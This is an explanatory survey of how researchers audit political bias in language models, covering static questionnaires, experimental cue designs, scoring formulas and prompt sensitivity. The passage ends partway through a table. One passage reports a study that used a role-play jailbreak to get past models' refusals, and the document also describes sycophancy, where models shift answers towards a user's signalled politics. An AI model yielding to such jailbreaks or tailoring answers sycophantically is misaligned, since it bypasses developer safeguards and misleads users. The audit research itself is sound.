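# Experimental and static audits of political bias in generative models

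## Political bias in generative models and the two ways to audit it

Generative models are computer programs that learn statistical patterns from large collections of text, images or other material and produce similar new material. The ones that matter most for politics are large language models, which write text and power assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a February 2026 poll in which 39 percent of US voters said they were at least somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates or elections.

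Auditing a model, as Metaxa and Engler use the term, means querying it repeatedly with controlled inputs and inferring its behaviour from the outputs, without access to its internals. Audits of political bias follow two basic designs. In a static audit, researchers give the model a fixed set of questions under one standard prompt and report its position. In an experimental audit, they change one feature of the prompt, hold the rest fixed and report how the answer changes. The widely repeated finding that chatbots lean left comes mostly from static audits.

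### From question to answer

A model splits the text it receives, called a prompt, into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It estimates how probable each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how it picks. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so repeating a question produces nearly the same answer. At higher temperatures, it sometimes picks less probable tokens, so it can agree with a statement in one run and disagree with it in the next. Each answer is a single draw from a distribution, so an auditor who wants the typical answer has to ask more than once.

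Developers usually put a system prompt before the user's words, a set of standing instructions that may include rules for political questions. Many researchers avoid the system prompt by using the API, a programming interface that gives them the model without the consumer chatbot around it. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, uses "model" for the trained network and "assistant" for the whole product, including the system prompt and any filters that block or alter inputs or outputs. A political lean in one does not necessarily appear in the other.

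Training happens in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. This alone does not make it answer questions. Timoneda explains that a model at this stage might well continue "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany. Instruction tuning, which uses examples of prompts paired with good responses, teaches it to reply "Paris". The next stage is preference training, usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, human annotators rank them, and a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings. Developers then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. This stage openly involves political judgment, because somebody has to decide which questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion. Annotators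 also tend to prefer agreeable answers, which is one proposed source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

### Three things called political bias

Political bias in a model has no agreed definition. Anthropic, which develops Claude, acknowledged this when it published its own test, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) also found no general definition in the research literature. People use the phrase for three different things and can easily switch between them without noticing.

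The most familiar is a position on issues: the model's answers favour higher taxes, say, or tighter borders. Faulborn and colleagues turn this into a number. They sort political statements into left and right ones, and for each direction *d* they count the answers that agree (*A*), disagree (*D*) or stay neutral (*N*):

$$B_d = \frac{A_d - D_d}{A_d + D_d + N_d}, \qquad \text{total bias} = \frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

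The total score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with every statement, left and right alike, scores (1 − 1)/2 = 0. This is deliberate, because political scientists generally define an ideology as a set of connected and stable ideas, and a model that endorses both sides of everything doesn't have one by that definition.

A model can treat opposing sides unequally without expressing an opinion. For example, it might decline to give any opinion on abortion but write a strong essay for one side and a weak one for the other. Anthropic tests for this with paired prompts, which are two requests on the same subject from opposite political directions, and compares the responses.

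Another form of political bias is unequal treatment of users, where the answer varies with who is asking. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, separate fairness towards the user in the conversation from fairness towards third parties, such as job applicants whom a model ranks. They studied names that suggest a gender or race, but the idea applies directly to politics. Timoneda points out that a newspaper has an editorial line but prints one text for all its readers, whereas an assistant writes a new text for each. A user who gets a balanced answer can't know that somebody else got a partisan one, so finding the difference requires a systematic comparison across conversations.

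A single test can cover all three kinds of bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores answers on five axes. Presenting political opinions as the model's own concerns its position, and asymmetric coverage concerns its treatment of sides. Dismissing the user's viewpoint and amplifying it both concern its treatment of the person asking. Unjustified refusal could belong under any of the three. Still, evidence of one kind of bias is weak evidence of another, because a model could lean left on every issue while arguing either side equally well and telling every user the same thing.

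### The two designs in symbols

Write *Y*(*c*) for the stance score of an answer under condition *c*, where a condition is one version of the prompt, and write "ref" for the reference prompt, the standard wording with no political cue. *E* stands for the average over the questions and over the randomness of sampling. A static audit estimates

$$E[Y(\text{ref})]$$

and this average is the model's baseline. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a static audit that a patient person could repeat by hand. The researchers put two public political quizzes to seven chatbots, introduced each question with the same neutral sentence about preferences, opened a new chat for every question and generated each response three times. They kept the most frequent answer and entered it into the quiz.

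An experimental audit estimates a difference from the baseline, or else a contrast between two opposed cues:

$$E[Y(c)] - E[Y(\text{ref})] \qquad \text{or} \qquad E[Y(\text{right cue})] - E[Y(\text{left cue})]$$

This subtraction takes some care with human subjects, because a person who has heard one wording cannot unhear it before getting the other. Experimenters therefore usually assign people to wordings at random and compare groups. A language model starts each new conversation afresh, unless a memory feature carries information across, so a researcher can put the same question to the same model under both conditions. But when Eloundou and colleagues replayed stored chats under different user names, they could replay only the opening message, because a different first reply from the model might have led the real user to write something else.

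To see what the subtraction adds, suppose three models' answers are scored from −2 (strongly left) to +2 (strongly right), and each model averages −0.8 under the reference prompt.

| Model | Reference prompt | Right-wing cue | Left-wing cue | Effect of right-wing cue | Effect of left-wing cue | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 | +0.3 | −0.9 | +1.1 | −0.1 | 1.2 |
| B | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
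| C | −0.8 | −0.2 | −1.4 | +0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 |

The three models score the same on a static audit. Under the right-wing cue, model A crosses the centre and model B barely moves, so the two would behave quite differently for a conservative user. Models with the same contrast can also respond differently. Models A and C both have a contrast of 1.2 points, but model C moves equally far in both directions, while nearly all of model A's movement is to the right. Only the reference prompt reveals this difference, so it is worth including even when the contrast is the quantity of interest. The reference prompt arm also serves as a static audit.

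Two recent studies make the same argument about real models. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) warn that models with identical baselines may behave very differently once a system prompt pushes them. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) want audits to report susceptibility to political signals alongside the baseline. On a chart with an economic and a social axis, the difference from baseline is an arrow with a length and a direction. Bućan and colleagues use the arrow's length, averaged over twelve political personas, as their main measure. Because a model that moved the wrong way would score as well on length as one that followed its instructions, they separately measure how close each model came to the intended position.

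Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that a baseline score from a single prompt mixes at least three things: the model's own disposition, the political make-up of the question pool, and accommodation, meaning movement of the answer towards the politics that the prompt or the user signals. Subtracting one score from another deals with the question pool reasonably well, because both scores use the same questions and any constant tilt cancels. It does not recover the disposition, because the model may infer from the form of any prompt what sort of person is asking. An experiment therefore measures how far the answers move but leaves the starting point as ambiguous as before.

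Refusals complicate both designs. Timoneda imagines three systems scored from 0 to 10 on abortion. The first refuses every question, and scorers typically place refusals at the midpoint. The second gives everyone the same balanced answer. The third gives liberals pro-choice answers and conservatives pro-life ones. All three can average 5. Timoneda therefore records whether a system takes a position as a separate outcome from which position it takes. Analyzing only the answers that take a position is also risky, because different cues may change which questions or users the model answers.

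### Surveys, false applicants and sock puppets

A static audit gives a model an opinion survey, and some of the questionnaires come from polling organisations. Pollsters ask everyone the same questions in the same words so that differences among the answers reflect differences among the people. They have also long known that respondents adjust their answers to the person who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel treat these interviewer effects as the human precedent for their own experiment. Survey experiments use such sensitivity by giving randomly chosen parts of a sample different versions of a question. A change in the answer caused by how a question is worded or introduced is called a framing effect. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues look for framing effects in models by writing "illegal immigrants" in one version of a question and "undocumented migrants" in the other.

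*Auditing Algorithms*, by Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), traces the word "audit" in this field to the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, where economists devised audit studies in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Some audit studies send actors to pose as tenants or borrowers, but two actors always differ in more than race. Correspondence studies avoid this problem by sending letters or applications that are identical except for one detail. Eloundou and colleagues recount the best-known example, in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious applications. Those with white-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks than those with distinctly Black-sounding names. Timoneda applies the same logic to six AI systems, using 7,500 conversations in which scripted users differ only in a randomly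 assigned political identity.

Between the letters and the chatbots came the audits of online platforms. Sandvig and colleagues sketched five ways to carry them out:

- reading the platform's code
- collecting reports from its users about what they see
- scraping, which means sending automated queries and recording the results
- running "sock puppets", programs that pose as users
- recruiting people to act as testers

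They pointed out that user reports and scraping involve no manipulation or random assignment, which makes causes hard to establish. A static audit through an API is close to a scraping audit. An experimental audit with an asker cue, a statement in the prompt about who is asking, is close to a sock-puppet audit in which a single sentence describes the fake user. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in a later survey with the same main title, *Auditing Algorithms*, emphasize that the content under study keeps changing, a difficulty that chatbots have since made worse.

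Housing researchers sampled many landlords to estimate how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an algorithm audit usually targets one platform. Treating a thousand answers from one model as if they came from a thousand respondents produces falsely narrow margins of error. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, lists this mistake among the common threats to such studies.

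### Reliability and three kinds of validity

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement when someone repeats it. Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab, was inconsistent in the Brookings audit, where its responses to the same question differed on 42.5 percent of 80 questions. Lin gives the standard result that a measure's correlation with any outside criterion cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.40 has a maximum correlation of about 0.63. Repeating identical questions does not show how wording and answer format affect the answers. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, warns that a single run of a questionnaire mixes a model's real dispositions with measurement artefacts.

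Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The Political Compass Test (PCT) is a public 62-item quiz that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. Faulborn and colleagues single out its statement on whether astrology explains many things as irrelevant to politics. Agreement between tests is another check on validity. Brookings found that Grok had moved clearly to the right on the PCT since earlier testing, yet a Pew Research Center quiz placed it on the left, as an "establishment liberal". These results do not strictly conflict, because a model can move right and still be left of centre, but either quiz alone would have given a rather different picture of Grok.

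An experiment has internal validity if the thing the researcher changed is what caused the answer to change. When Törnberg and Schimmel opened their prompts with "As a conservative Republican", six models shifted to the right, but any personal introduction might have changed their answers. So the experiment also included a condition in which the asker was a university researcher auditing AI. In that condition, the share of survey questions on which each model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' stayed within five percentage points of its share with no introduction. This is good evidence that the partisan content of the introduction caused the shift. A plain static audit doesn't need such a control because it makes no causal claim.

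Ecological validity is the degree to which test conditions resemble ordinary use. Forced choice, which makes the model pick one of the listed answers, has low ecological validity. Someone curious about immigration policy will probably ask for an explanation and will rarely ask for a letter from A to D. Faulborn and colleagues and OpenAI both object to multiple-choice tests for this reason. Realism can also conflict with reliability. Lin observes that answers are steadiest at temperature 0, which may be the setting least like a deployed chatbot. Experimental designs can be unrealistic too, since few people announce their party before asking a question. Timoneda's scripted users first reveal their politics through small talk, which is more realistic, but after the assistant's first reply, two such conversations differ in more than the user's politics.

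## Fixed questionnaires: how they are scored and what they find

A static audit requires five decisions: which questions to ask, how to get an answer that fits the options, how to code each answer as left or right, how to combine the codes into a score, and what to compare the score with. Most auditors take at least the questions from an existing questionnaire written for people.

### Choosing the questions

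The PCT is the usual choice. It has been online since 2001, and its 62 propositions include "The freer the market, the freer the people" and "All authority should be questioned". Respondents pick one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The answers produce two coordinates. *PRISM* (2024) describes the economic axis as running from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and the social axis from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian).

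Faulborn and colleagues object that the PCT's makers document little about how they developed the propositions or whom they tested them on. Several propositions are also loaded, so their wording pushes respondents towards one answer. When Faulborn and colleagues compared the PCT with statements from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades, the PCT exaggerated the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5.

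Opinion polls are better documented. Törnberg and Schimmel use 25 questions from the Pew Political Typology, a quiz that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, uses to sort Americans into political groups. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes most of its questions from the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of US voters. An audit built from good survey questions can still be lopsided, because the choice of questions determines how much weight each issue gets. Two of the four abortion questions in *Beyond Partisan Leaning* ask whether life begins at conception, once with the word "fetus" and once with "embryo", so a model's view on that point counts twice.

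European auditors often use voting-advice applications, websites that help people find the party closest to their views. Before an election, parties state their positions on a list of policy statements, and voters respond to the same list. Germany's version, the Wahl-O-Mat, had 38 statements for the 2025 federal election. Kurtulus and Kruspe, in *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, gave all 38 to ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek and compared the answers with the parties' official positions.

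### Forcing a choice

*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical template. A system message tells the model that it is answering a standardized political attitude survey for academic research. The model must return a single code, such as "SA" for "strongly agree", with no explanation. Each of 26 models completed each questionnaire ten times at a temperature of 0.7, with the conversation cleared between runs.

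An auditor with access to a model's token probabilities can score its answers without sampling. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues ended each prompt where the answer would begin, read the probability of each of the four answer labels and rescaled these to add up to one. If "agree" has a probability of 60 percent and "disagree" 40 percent, the score is the average of the values assigned to those two answers, weighted by their probabilities.

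Chatbots often decline political questions, and an early audit of ChatGPT by Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, published in *Public Choice*, was disputed partly for this reason. According to *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), they told the model to choose one of the four PCT options without giving any details, and also asked it what an average Democrat and an average Republican would choose. They shuffled the questions, repeated the test 100 times and got a position of around (−4, −4). *POW* (2025) reports that they concluded ChatGPT consistently favoured the Democrats in the US, Lula in Brazil and Labour in the UK. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that the study had tested an older OpenAI model, and that ChatGPT itself declined to give an opinion on most of the questions when they asked it.

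If a chatbot normally declines to answer a question, a forced answer describes behaviour that its users rarely see. Peng and colleagues measured how often models responded. They first asked each question plainly. When that failed, they used a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, in this case by telling it to play a character free of the usual rules. The average response rate across 43 models was 66 percent. Models with public weights averaged 76 percent and closed commercial models 45 percent. For most models the plain prompt and the jailbreak produced very similar answers, so the jailbreak probably didn't distort the results much. But this comparison leaves out the questions that a model refused under both prompts, and for the closed models those could be a large and unrepresentative share.

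### Coding the answers and adding them up

Törnberg and Schimmel score the PCT with their own rule, which counts "strongly agree" as +2, "agree" as +1, "disagree" as −1 and "strongly disagree" as −2. They reverse the sign for statements where agreeing is the left-wing answer, then average over the items to get a score from −2 (left) to +2 (right).

Peng and colleagues sort answers into pro-Democrat, pro-Republican and neutral. Wanting more agents on the Mexican border, for instance, is pro-Republican. They then combine the direction of the answers with their consistency:

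$$\text{direction} = \frac{N_{\text{Dem}} - N_{\text{Rep}}}{N}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad \text{score} = \text{direction} \times \left(1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 3}\right)$$

Here *p* is the share of answers in each category. *H*, the entropy, is 0 when all answers fall in one category and about 1.58 when they are spread evenly over the three. A score of +1 means consistently Democratic answers, so the sign convention is the reverse of the PCT's.

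The consistency penalty is large. Suppose a model gives the Democratic answer 80 percent of the time and the Republican answer 20 percent. Its direction is 0.6 and its entropy is 0.72, which gives a score of 0.33. Peng and colleagues label scores from 0 to 0.4 "center-left", so a four-to-one preference for the Democratic answer counts as moderate. They acknowledge that a score near zero could mean either neutrality or inconsistency.

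### Comparing a model with parties and voters

A score on an invented scale is hard to interpret without a benchmark, such as parties' positions in a voting-advice application or their voting records in parliament. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) tests models by having them predict votes and comparing the predictions with how real parties voted. It then places models and parties on one map, using dimensions from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. It found that the models were left-leaning or centrist, with a clear negative bias towards right-conservative parties.

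Comparing a model with ordinary voters requires measuring how far apart two sets of answers are. Törnberg and Schimmel, following Santurkar and colleagues, use the Wasserstein distance. Suppose an invented statement has four ordered answers, with the following shares.

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Democrats | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
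| Republicans | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

Write *F*(*k*) for the share of answers that fall in the first *k* options. With *K* options, the distance between two groups *P* and *Q* is

$$W(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \left| F_P(k) - F_Q(k) \right|$$

The running totals are 0.60, 1.00 and 1.00 for the model, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95 for Democrats, and 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 for Republicans. Adding the gaps between these totals gives a distance from the model of 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.35 for Democrats and 0.50 + 0.70 + 0.40 = 1.60 for Republicans. To match the model's distribution, Democrats would have to move an average of about a third of a step along the scale, and Republicans 1.6 steps. Dividing by the largest possible distance, 3, gives 0.12 and 0.53, so the model counts as closer to Democrats on this item. A cruder measure based only on how much the answers overlap would treat "agree" and "strongly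 disagree" as equally far from "strongly agree".

Törnberg and Schimmel did this for 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing panel of survey respondents. When given no information about the asker, six models from five developers were closer to Democrats on 57 to 63 percent of the questions. The parties barely disagree on many of these questions, so being a little closer to one of them means very little. On the 293 most partisan questions, the share was 75 to 82 percent.

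The comparison has two weak points. First, the human answers date from 2017 to 2021, so the models of 2026 are compared with the parties of several years earlier. Second, the main run took only one answer per question, so the model's "distribution" puts all its weight on that answer. In the example above, a model that answered "agree" once would be 0.75 from Democrats and 1.20 from Republicans. The order is the same, but no single answer can match the distribution of a divided electorate. Törnberg and Schimmel did repeat part of the experiment three more times, and most answers stayed the same.

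### Inside the Political Compass Test

The PCT's exact scoring formula is private, so Sakhawat and colleagues, for example, submitted their models' answers to the official website and used the coordinates it returned. Debevc and colleagues reconstructed the formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a linear model that gives each answer a weight. On 50 held-out sets, the reconstruction was typically off by about 0.003 points on the 20-point scale.

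Eighteen items affect the economic coordinate and 43 affect the social one. The remaining item, which says that a free market needs restrictions on multinationals that create monopolies, affects neither. Because the economic axis has fewer items, each carries more weight. Switching an economic item from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 points on the social coordinate for a social item.

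Random answers average out at the centre, (0, 0), though scores from single random questionnaires vary, with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. A moderate model and a model that cannot do the task should therefore both score near the centre. Debevc and colleagues distinguished the two by checking individual items. For the smallest model, Gemma 3 with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), exactly half of the most probable answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction, which is the chance level. For the 27-billion-parameter version, about 70 percent did. The small model scores near the centre, but its answers seem almost unrelated to the questions.

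A model that habitually gives the same answer can also appear to have an ideology. Always picking the first option gives a position of about (0, +4.36), well into authoritarian territory. In the reconstruction, agreement counts as right-wing on nine economic items and left-wing on the other nine, so a constant answer cancels out. The social items split 12 to 31, which leaves a surplus of 19 items pushing the score in the same direction. Each moves it by about half of the item's 0.47-point range, or 0.235 points, for a total of roughly 4.5. Language models tend to favour particular positions and labels in multiple-choice questions, which can look like a political view in an audit that never changes the order of the options. Debevc and colleagues averaged over four arrangements of labels and options, so a model that chose purely by position would score at the centre.

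Törnberg and Schimmel classified all 62 items by hand and found a similar imbalance. Agreement is the right-wing answer on 36 items and the left-wing answer on 20, and the other six are not political. On the social axis alone the split is 25 to 10. A model that answered "agree" to everything would score (36 − 20)/62, or about +0.26, on their scale from −2 to +2. The six models nevertheless scored between −1.23 and −0.42, and Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the imbalance strengthens the case for a left lean. This is right if models tend to agree with whatever they read, but if they tend to disagree, the same imbalance would push their scores left.

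The direction of the bias on the social axis is less certain than its size. Debevc and colleagues give "strongly disagree" as the first option, which would make constant disagreement look authoritarian, while Törnberg and Schimmel's count implies that constant agreement does. Faulborn and colleagues avoid the problem by pairing each statement with its political opposite.

### From ChatGPT to comparisons of dozens of models

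Bućan and colleagues summarize the early audits. Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023) gave ChatGPT 630 statements from voting-advice applications and found a consistent pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation. Rozado (2023) gave it 15 political orientation tests, and 14 placed it on the left. He later tested 24 conversational models (Rozado, 2024), and most scored left of centre on both economic and social questions. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared models with Pew's survey respondents and found that models trained on human feedback were disproportionately close to liberal, well-educated, high-income Americans. One badly written quiz is unlikely to explain a result that appears on so many instruments, but a flaw they share, such as the forced choice, could still contribute.

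Peng and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 43 models from 19 families that developers in the US, Europe, China and the Middle East had released between April 2023 and September 2024. Two models gave too few valid answers to score. Of the other 41, 12 were centre-right (29 percent), 19 centre-left (46 percent) and 10 left-leaning (24 percent), with an average score of +0.23. None scored below −0.4, the cut-off for a right-leaning label. This lean is milder than the PCT usually produces, partly because of the consistency penalty. Scores varied widely, even between models from the same company. Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters had the lowest score (−0.39), while its Gemini 1.5 Pro had one of the highest (+0.80).

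Sakhawat and colleagues tested newer models, from late 2025, and found much more uniformity. On the PCT, 25 of their 26 models landed in the libertarian-left quadrant. Their abstract gives this as 96.3 percent, though 25 out of 26 is 96.2 percent. Adding seven models from a separate part of the study brings the figure to 31 out of 33. The table below shows some of the models' positions, averaged over ten runs. The last column shows scores on the separate authority scale of SapplyValues, another online quiz, where positive scores are more authoritarian.

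| Model | PCT economic | PCT social | SapplyValues authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −6.54 | −7.79 | +1.30 |
| GPT-5 | −5.39 | −6.07 | +1.67 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | −4.62 | −5.51 | +1.40 |
| Grok 4 | −0.44 | −5.81 | −4.43 |
| Command R | −1.42 | +0.58 | +0.10 |

The quadrant count hides most of this variation. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro share a quadrant but are six points apart on the economic axis. Grok 4 is so close to the economic centre that changing its answer on a single economic item from the most left-wing option to the most right-wing would move it to the other side. Command R, the one exception among the 26, is past zero on the social axis by less than its standard deviation across the ten runs (0.78).

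Audits have produced conflicting results on whether larger models lean further left. *Large Means Left* (2025) reports that they do, based on how closely models agreed with the parties in the German parliament on Wahl-O-Mat statements. It also found effects of release date and the language of the statements, but not of the model's country of origin. Peng and colleagues found no significant link between political orientation and size, release date or region. The results of Debevc and colleagues suggest a possible explanation for at least part of a size effect. If small models answer nearly at random, they will score near the centre, and a larger model will appear more left-wing simply because it responds to what the statements mean. Nobody has shown that this accounts for the German result, but an audit of model size ought to check for it.

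### What the design does well, and what a coordinate cannot show

Fixed answers are easy to collect and score in large numbers. Ten runs of the PCT on 26 models produce 16,120 answers, each a few characters long, and a program can score them without judging what the model meant. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the format on these grounds, since its experiments involved millions of responses and would have been impractical if the models had written freely. A shared questionnaire also puts models from rival developers on one scale. When the questions come from a real survey or a voting-advice application, the scale also includes people or parties, so readers can understand and check a claim such as "closer to Democrats than to Republicans on three quarters of partisan questions".

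The PCT offers no such reference point. The scoring formula determines its centre, and Debevc and colleagues see no reason to think that this matches the average view of any present-day public. A left-of-centre score therefore doesn't show that a model is to the left of its users. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues more broadly that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a neutral political position. "Political bias" presupposes one, because bias in statistics means the difference between an estimate and the truth.

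The names of the axes can mislead as well. Sakhawat and colleagues compared the PCT with SapplyValues and 8Values and found that its economic axis correlates strongly with theirs (about 0.92 and 0.91). But across models, the PCT's social axis had almost no correlation with the SapplyValues authority scale (0.03) and a strong one with its scale of cultural progressivism (0.72). GPT-5, for example, is very libertarian on the PCT and slightly authoritarian on SapplyValues. They conclude that the PCT's social axis measures cultural values more than attitudes to authority. This is less clear than it seems, because the PCT's social axis also correlates at 0.74 with the government axis of 8Values, so the SapplyValues authority scale may be the one that differs from the others. In either case, "libertarian" is an unreliable description of a model that mostly gives progressive answers on cultural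 questions.

A model can also score as moderate overall because its extreme positions on particular topics offset each other, as in work by Aldahoul and colleagues cited by Bućan and colleagues. Neutral rewording of the prompt can also shift a model's coordinates, although model identity explained over 90 percent of the variance when Sakhawat and colleagues tried ten versions of their instruction.

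For anyone who uses a model for real work, perhaps the most important question is whether its coordinate predicts anything outside the questionnaire. Sakhawat and colleagues had the same 26 models rate the political slant of 1,063 news articles, and compared the ratings with labels that the news aggregator Ground News compiles from media-monitoring organisations. As a group, the models rated articles slightly too far to the left and recognized far-left material more accurately than far-right material. But a model's economic position on the PCT did not predict its errors on right-leaning articles (*p* = 0.86), and its cultural progressivism did not significantly predict the gap between its errors on far-right and far-left articles (*p* = 0.07). With only 26 models, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship, especially in the second case. Still, the results do not justify using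 a compass position instead of testing a model on the task itself.

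## The same questionnaire under neutral changes of wording, format and language

A static audit reports a model's position under one prompt, but the auditor could equally have written "Please give your opinion on this statement" instead of "Do you agree?", or labelled the answer options with numbers instead of letters. Some researchers therefore keep the questionnaire and vary the wording, the order and labels of the options, the language, and whether the model writes a free-text answer before it chooses. None of these changes is intended to carry a political message. This design has features of both static and experimental audits because it changes the prompt on purpose, but mainly to find out how far to trust a static score.

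### Splitting the spread in two

Write *C* for a model's coordinate on one axis and *s* for a configuration, meaning one particular combination of wording, format and language. Debevc and colleagues split the variance of *C* with a standard identity, the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(C) = E_s\big[\mathrm{Var}(C \mid s)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_s\big(E[C \mid s]\big)$$

The first term, called response entropy, is the randomness in the model's sampled answers when the prompt stays fixed. The second, prompt sensitivity, is how much the average score differs from one prompt to the next.

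In an invented example, a model responds to a single statement, with agreement scored +1 and disagreement −1. It agrees 80 percent of the time under wording A and 40 percent under wording B, so its average scores are +0.6 and −0.2. The variance at a fixed prompt is 0.64 for A and 0.96 for B, and the average of the two is the response entropy, 0.80. Each average score is 0.4 from their midpoint, so prompt sensitivity is 0.16 and the total variance is 0.96. Repeating the same prompt averages out only the response entropy, so an auditor who happened to choose wording A will converge on +0.6, and one who chose B will converge on −0.2.

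At temperature 0, the model always agrees under A and always disagrees under B, so response entropy falls to zero and prompt sensitivity rises to 1. Each auditor now gets perfectly repeatable results, but the two sets of results contradict each other. Temperature 0 can therefore make a score look more stable than it is. Debevc and colleagues found something similar in their four largest models. As they lowered the temperature, the total spread stayed roughly flat, but the prompt accounted for more of it.

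When several features vary at once, prompt sensitivity splits further:

$$\mathrm{Var}_s\big(E[C \mid s]\big) \approx \sum_{k} \sigma_k^2 + \sigma_{\text{res}}^2$$

Here σ²ₖ is the variance due to one factor, such as language, and the residual is the variance that the separate factors don't explain, including the effects of their combinations. The split is approximate because the factors are only nearly independent in a sample of configurations.

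### Rewording the question

Paul Röttger and colleagues gave the first prominent warning in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). Most of the Political Compass Test (PCT) studies they reviewed forced the model to pick one of the four options. Models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose. Their answers also changed depending on how the prompt forced a choice, how the question was paraphrased, and whether they could write freely. *Beyond prompt brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) examined the reliability and consistency of models' political worldviews using voting-advice statements, free-text answers and varied prompts.

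Faulborn and colleagues did this on a larger scale. They took 89 statements from the PCT and from international values surveys, and had GPT-4 write two further versions of each, one reworded and one with the opposite political meaning. Each version appeared with ten openings, including a request for an opinion, a request to judge whether the statement was true, an emotional appeal and no opening at all. Eleven models answered all 30 combinations for each statement three times, giving 88,110 responses. Nine of the ten openings allowed free text, which a trained classifier sorted into agreement, disagreement, neutral and unrelated. They dropped the responses on which the classifier was less than 90 percent confident, about a third of the data.

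The models tested included base models (pre-trained only) and instruction-tuned ones. The prompt's opening could change whether a base model scored as left or right. Llama 2 with seven billion parameters scored moderately left when asked for its "opinion" and far to the right when asked to "please respond". The instruction-tuned models stayed left of centre or close to it under every opening, and GPT-3.5 varied the most among them. In eight of the eleven models, asking for a number from 1 to 5 gave a score far from the average of the other openings. The direction of the difference was not consistent, as this opening produced the most left-wing score for one Llama chat model but moved a Falcon model to the right.

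These results are limited evidence about the effects of neutral rewording, because a third of the statements reversed the political meaning and much of the instability came from base models. Almost nobody uses base models as chatbots, and the classifier often could not categorize their answers.

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, compared the effect of prompt wording with that of the settings that control how a model generates text. They gave the PCT to four small open models, using the ten prompts from Röttger's study and two values each of three settings, including temperature. Of the settings, only the number of beams (how many candidate continuations the model develops in parallel) had an effect, on both axes for Falcon and on the social axis for Llama. The prompt significantly affected economic scores in all four models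 but social scores only in Gemma. The tests show whether an effect exists but do not measure its size in compass points.

Kamal and colleagues also trained the models further on eight datasets, four of them political. The non-political datasets changed scores about as often as the political ones did. After training on summaries of scientific papers, Mistral's average economic score differed from the original model's by 4.3 points. Kamal and colleagues argue that this casts doubt on the test. Framing effects in human surveys are well established, so they are wrong to base part of this argument on the claim that people do not change their answers when a question is framed differently. A stronger reason to doubt the test is that a score that changes by four points after training on scientific summaries is unlikely to be measuring only political views.

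### Three hundred configurations of one test

Debevc and colleagues tested eight open models, with between one and 32 billion parameters. They simultaneously varied the language (14 in all), the introductory text, the phrasing of the instruction, whether the question or the options came first, the format of the answer labels and the order of the options. Some runs also instructed the model to hold particular political views, and the wording of that instruction varied too. Such runs had 134,400 possible combinations, far too many to test, so the team used Latin hypercube sampling, which picks a small set in which every value of every factor appears about equally often. Each sample had 300 configurations, so each language appeared about 21 times. Applying one sample to all 62 items requires 18,600 readings of the model's answer probabilities. The team drew a separate sample for every combination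 of model, political instruction and numerical precision of the model's weights.

With this much data, almost every factor had a statistically significant effect in the seven models above one billion parameters, so Debevc and colleagues rightly give more weight to effect size. The table gives the effects in points on the political compass, where negative means left or libertarian.

| Change to the test | Effect on the coordinates |
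|---|---|
| Language | Often about 0.5 to 0.8 points |
| Question first or options first | Consistently smaller than language |
| Lower numerical precision | The smallest effect in the larger models |
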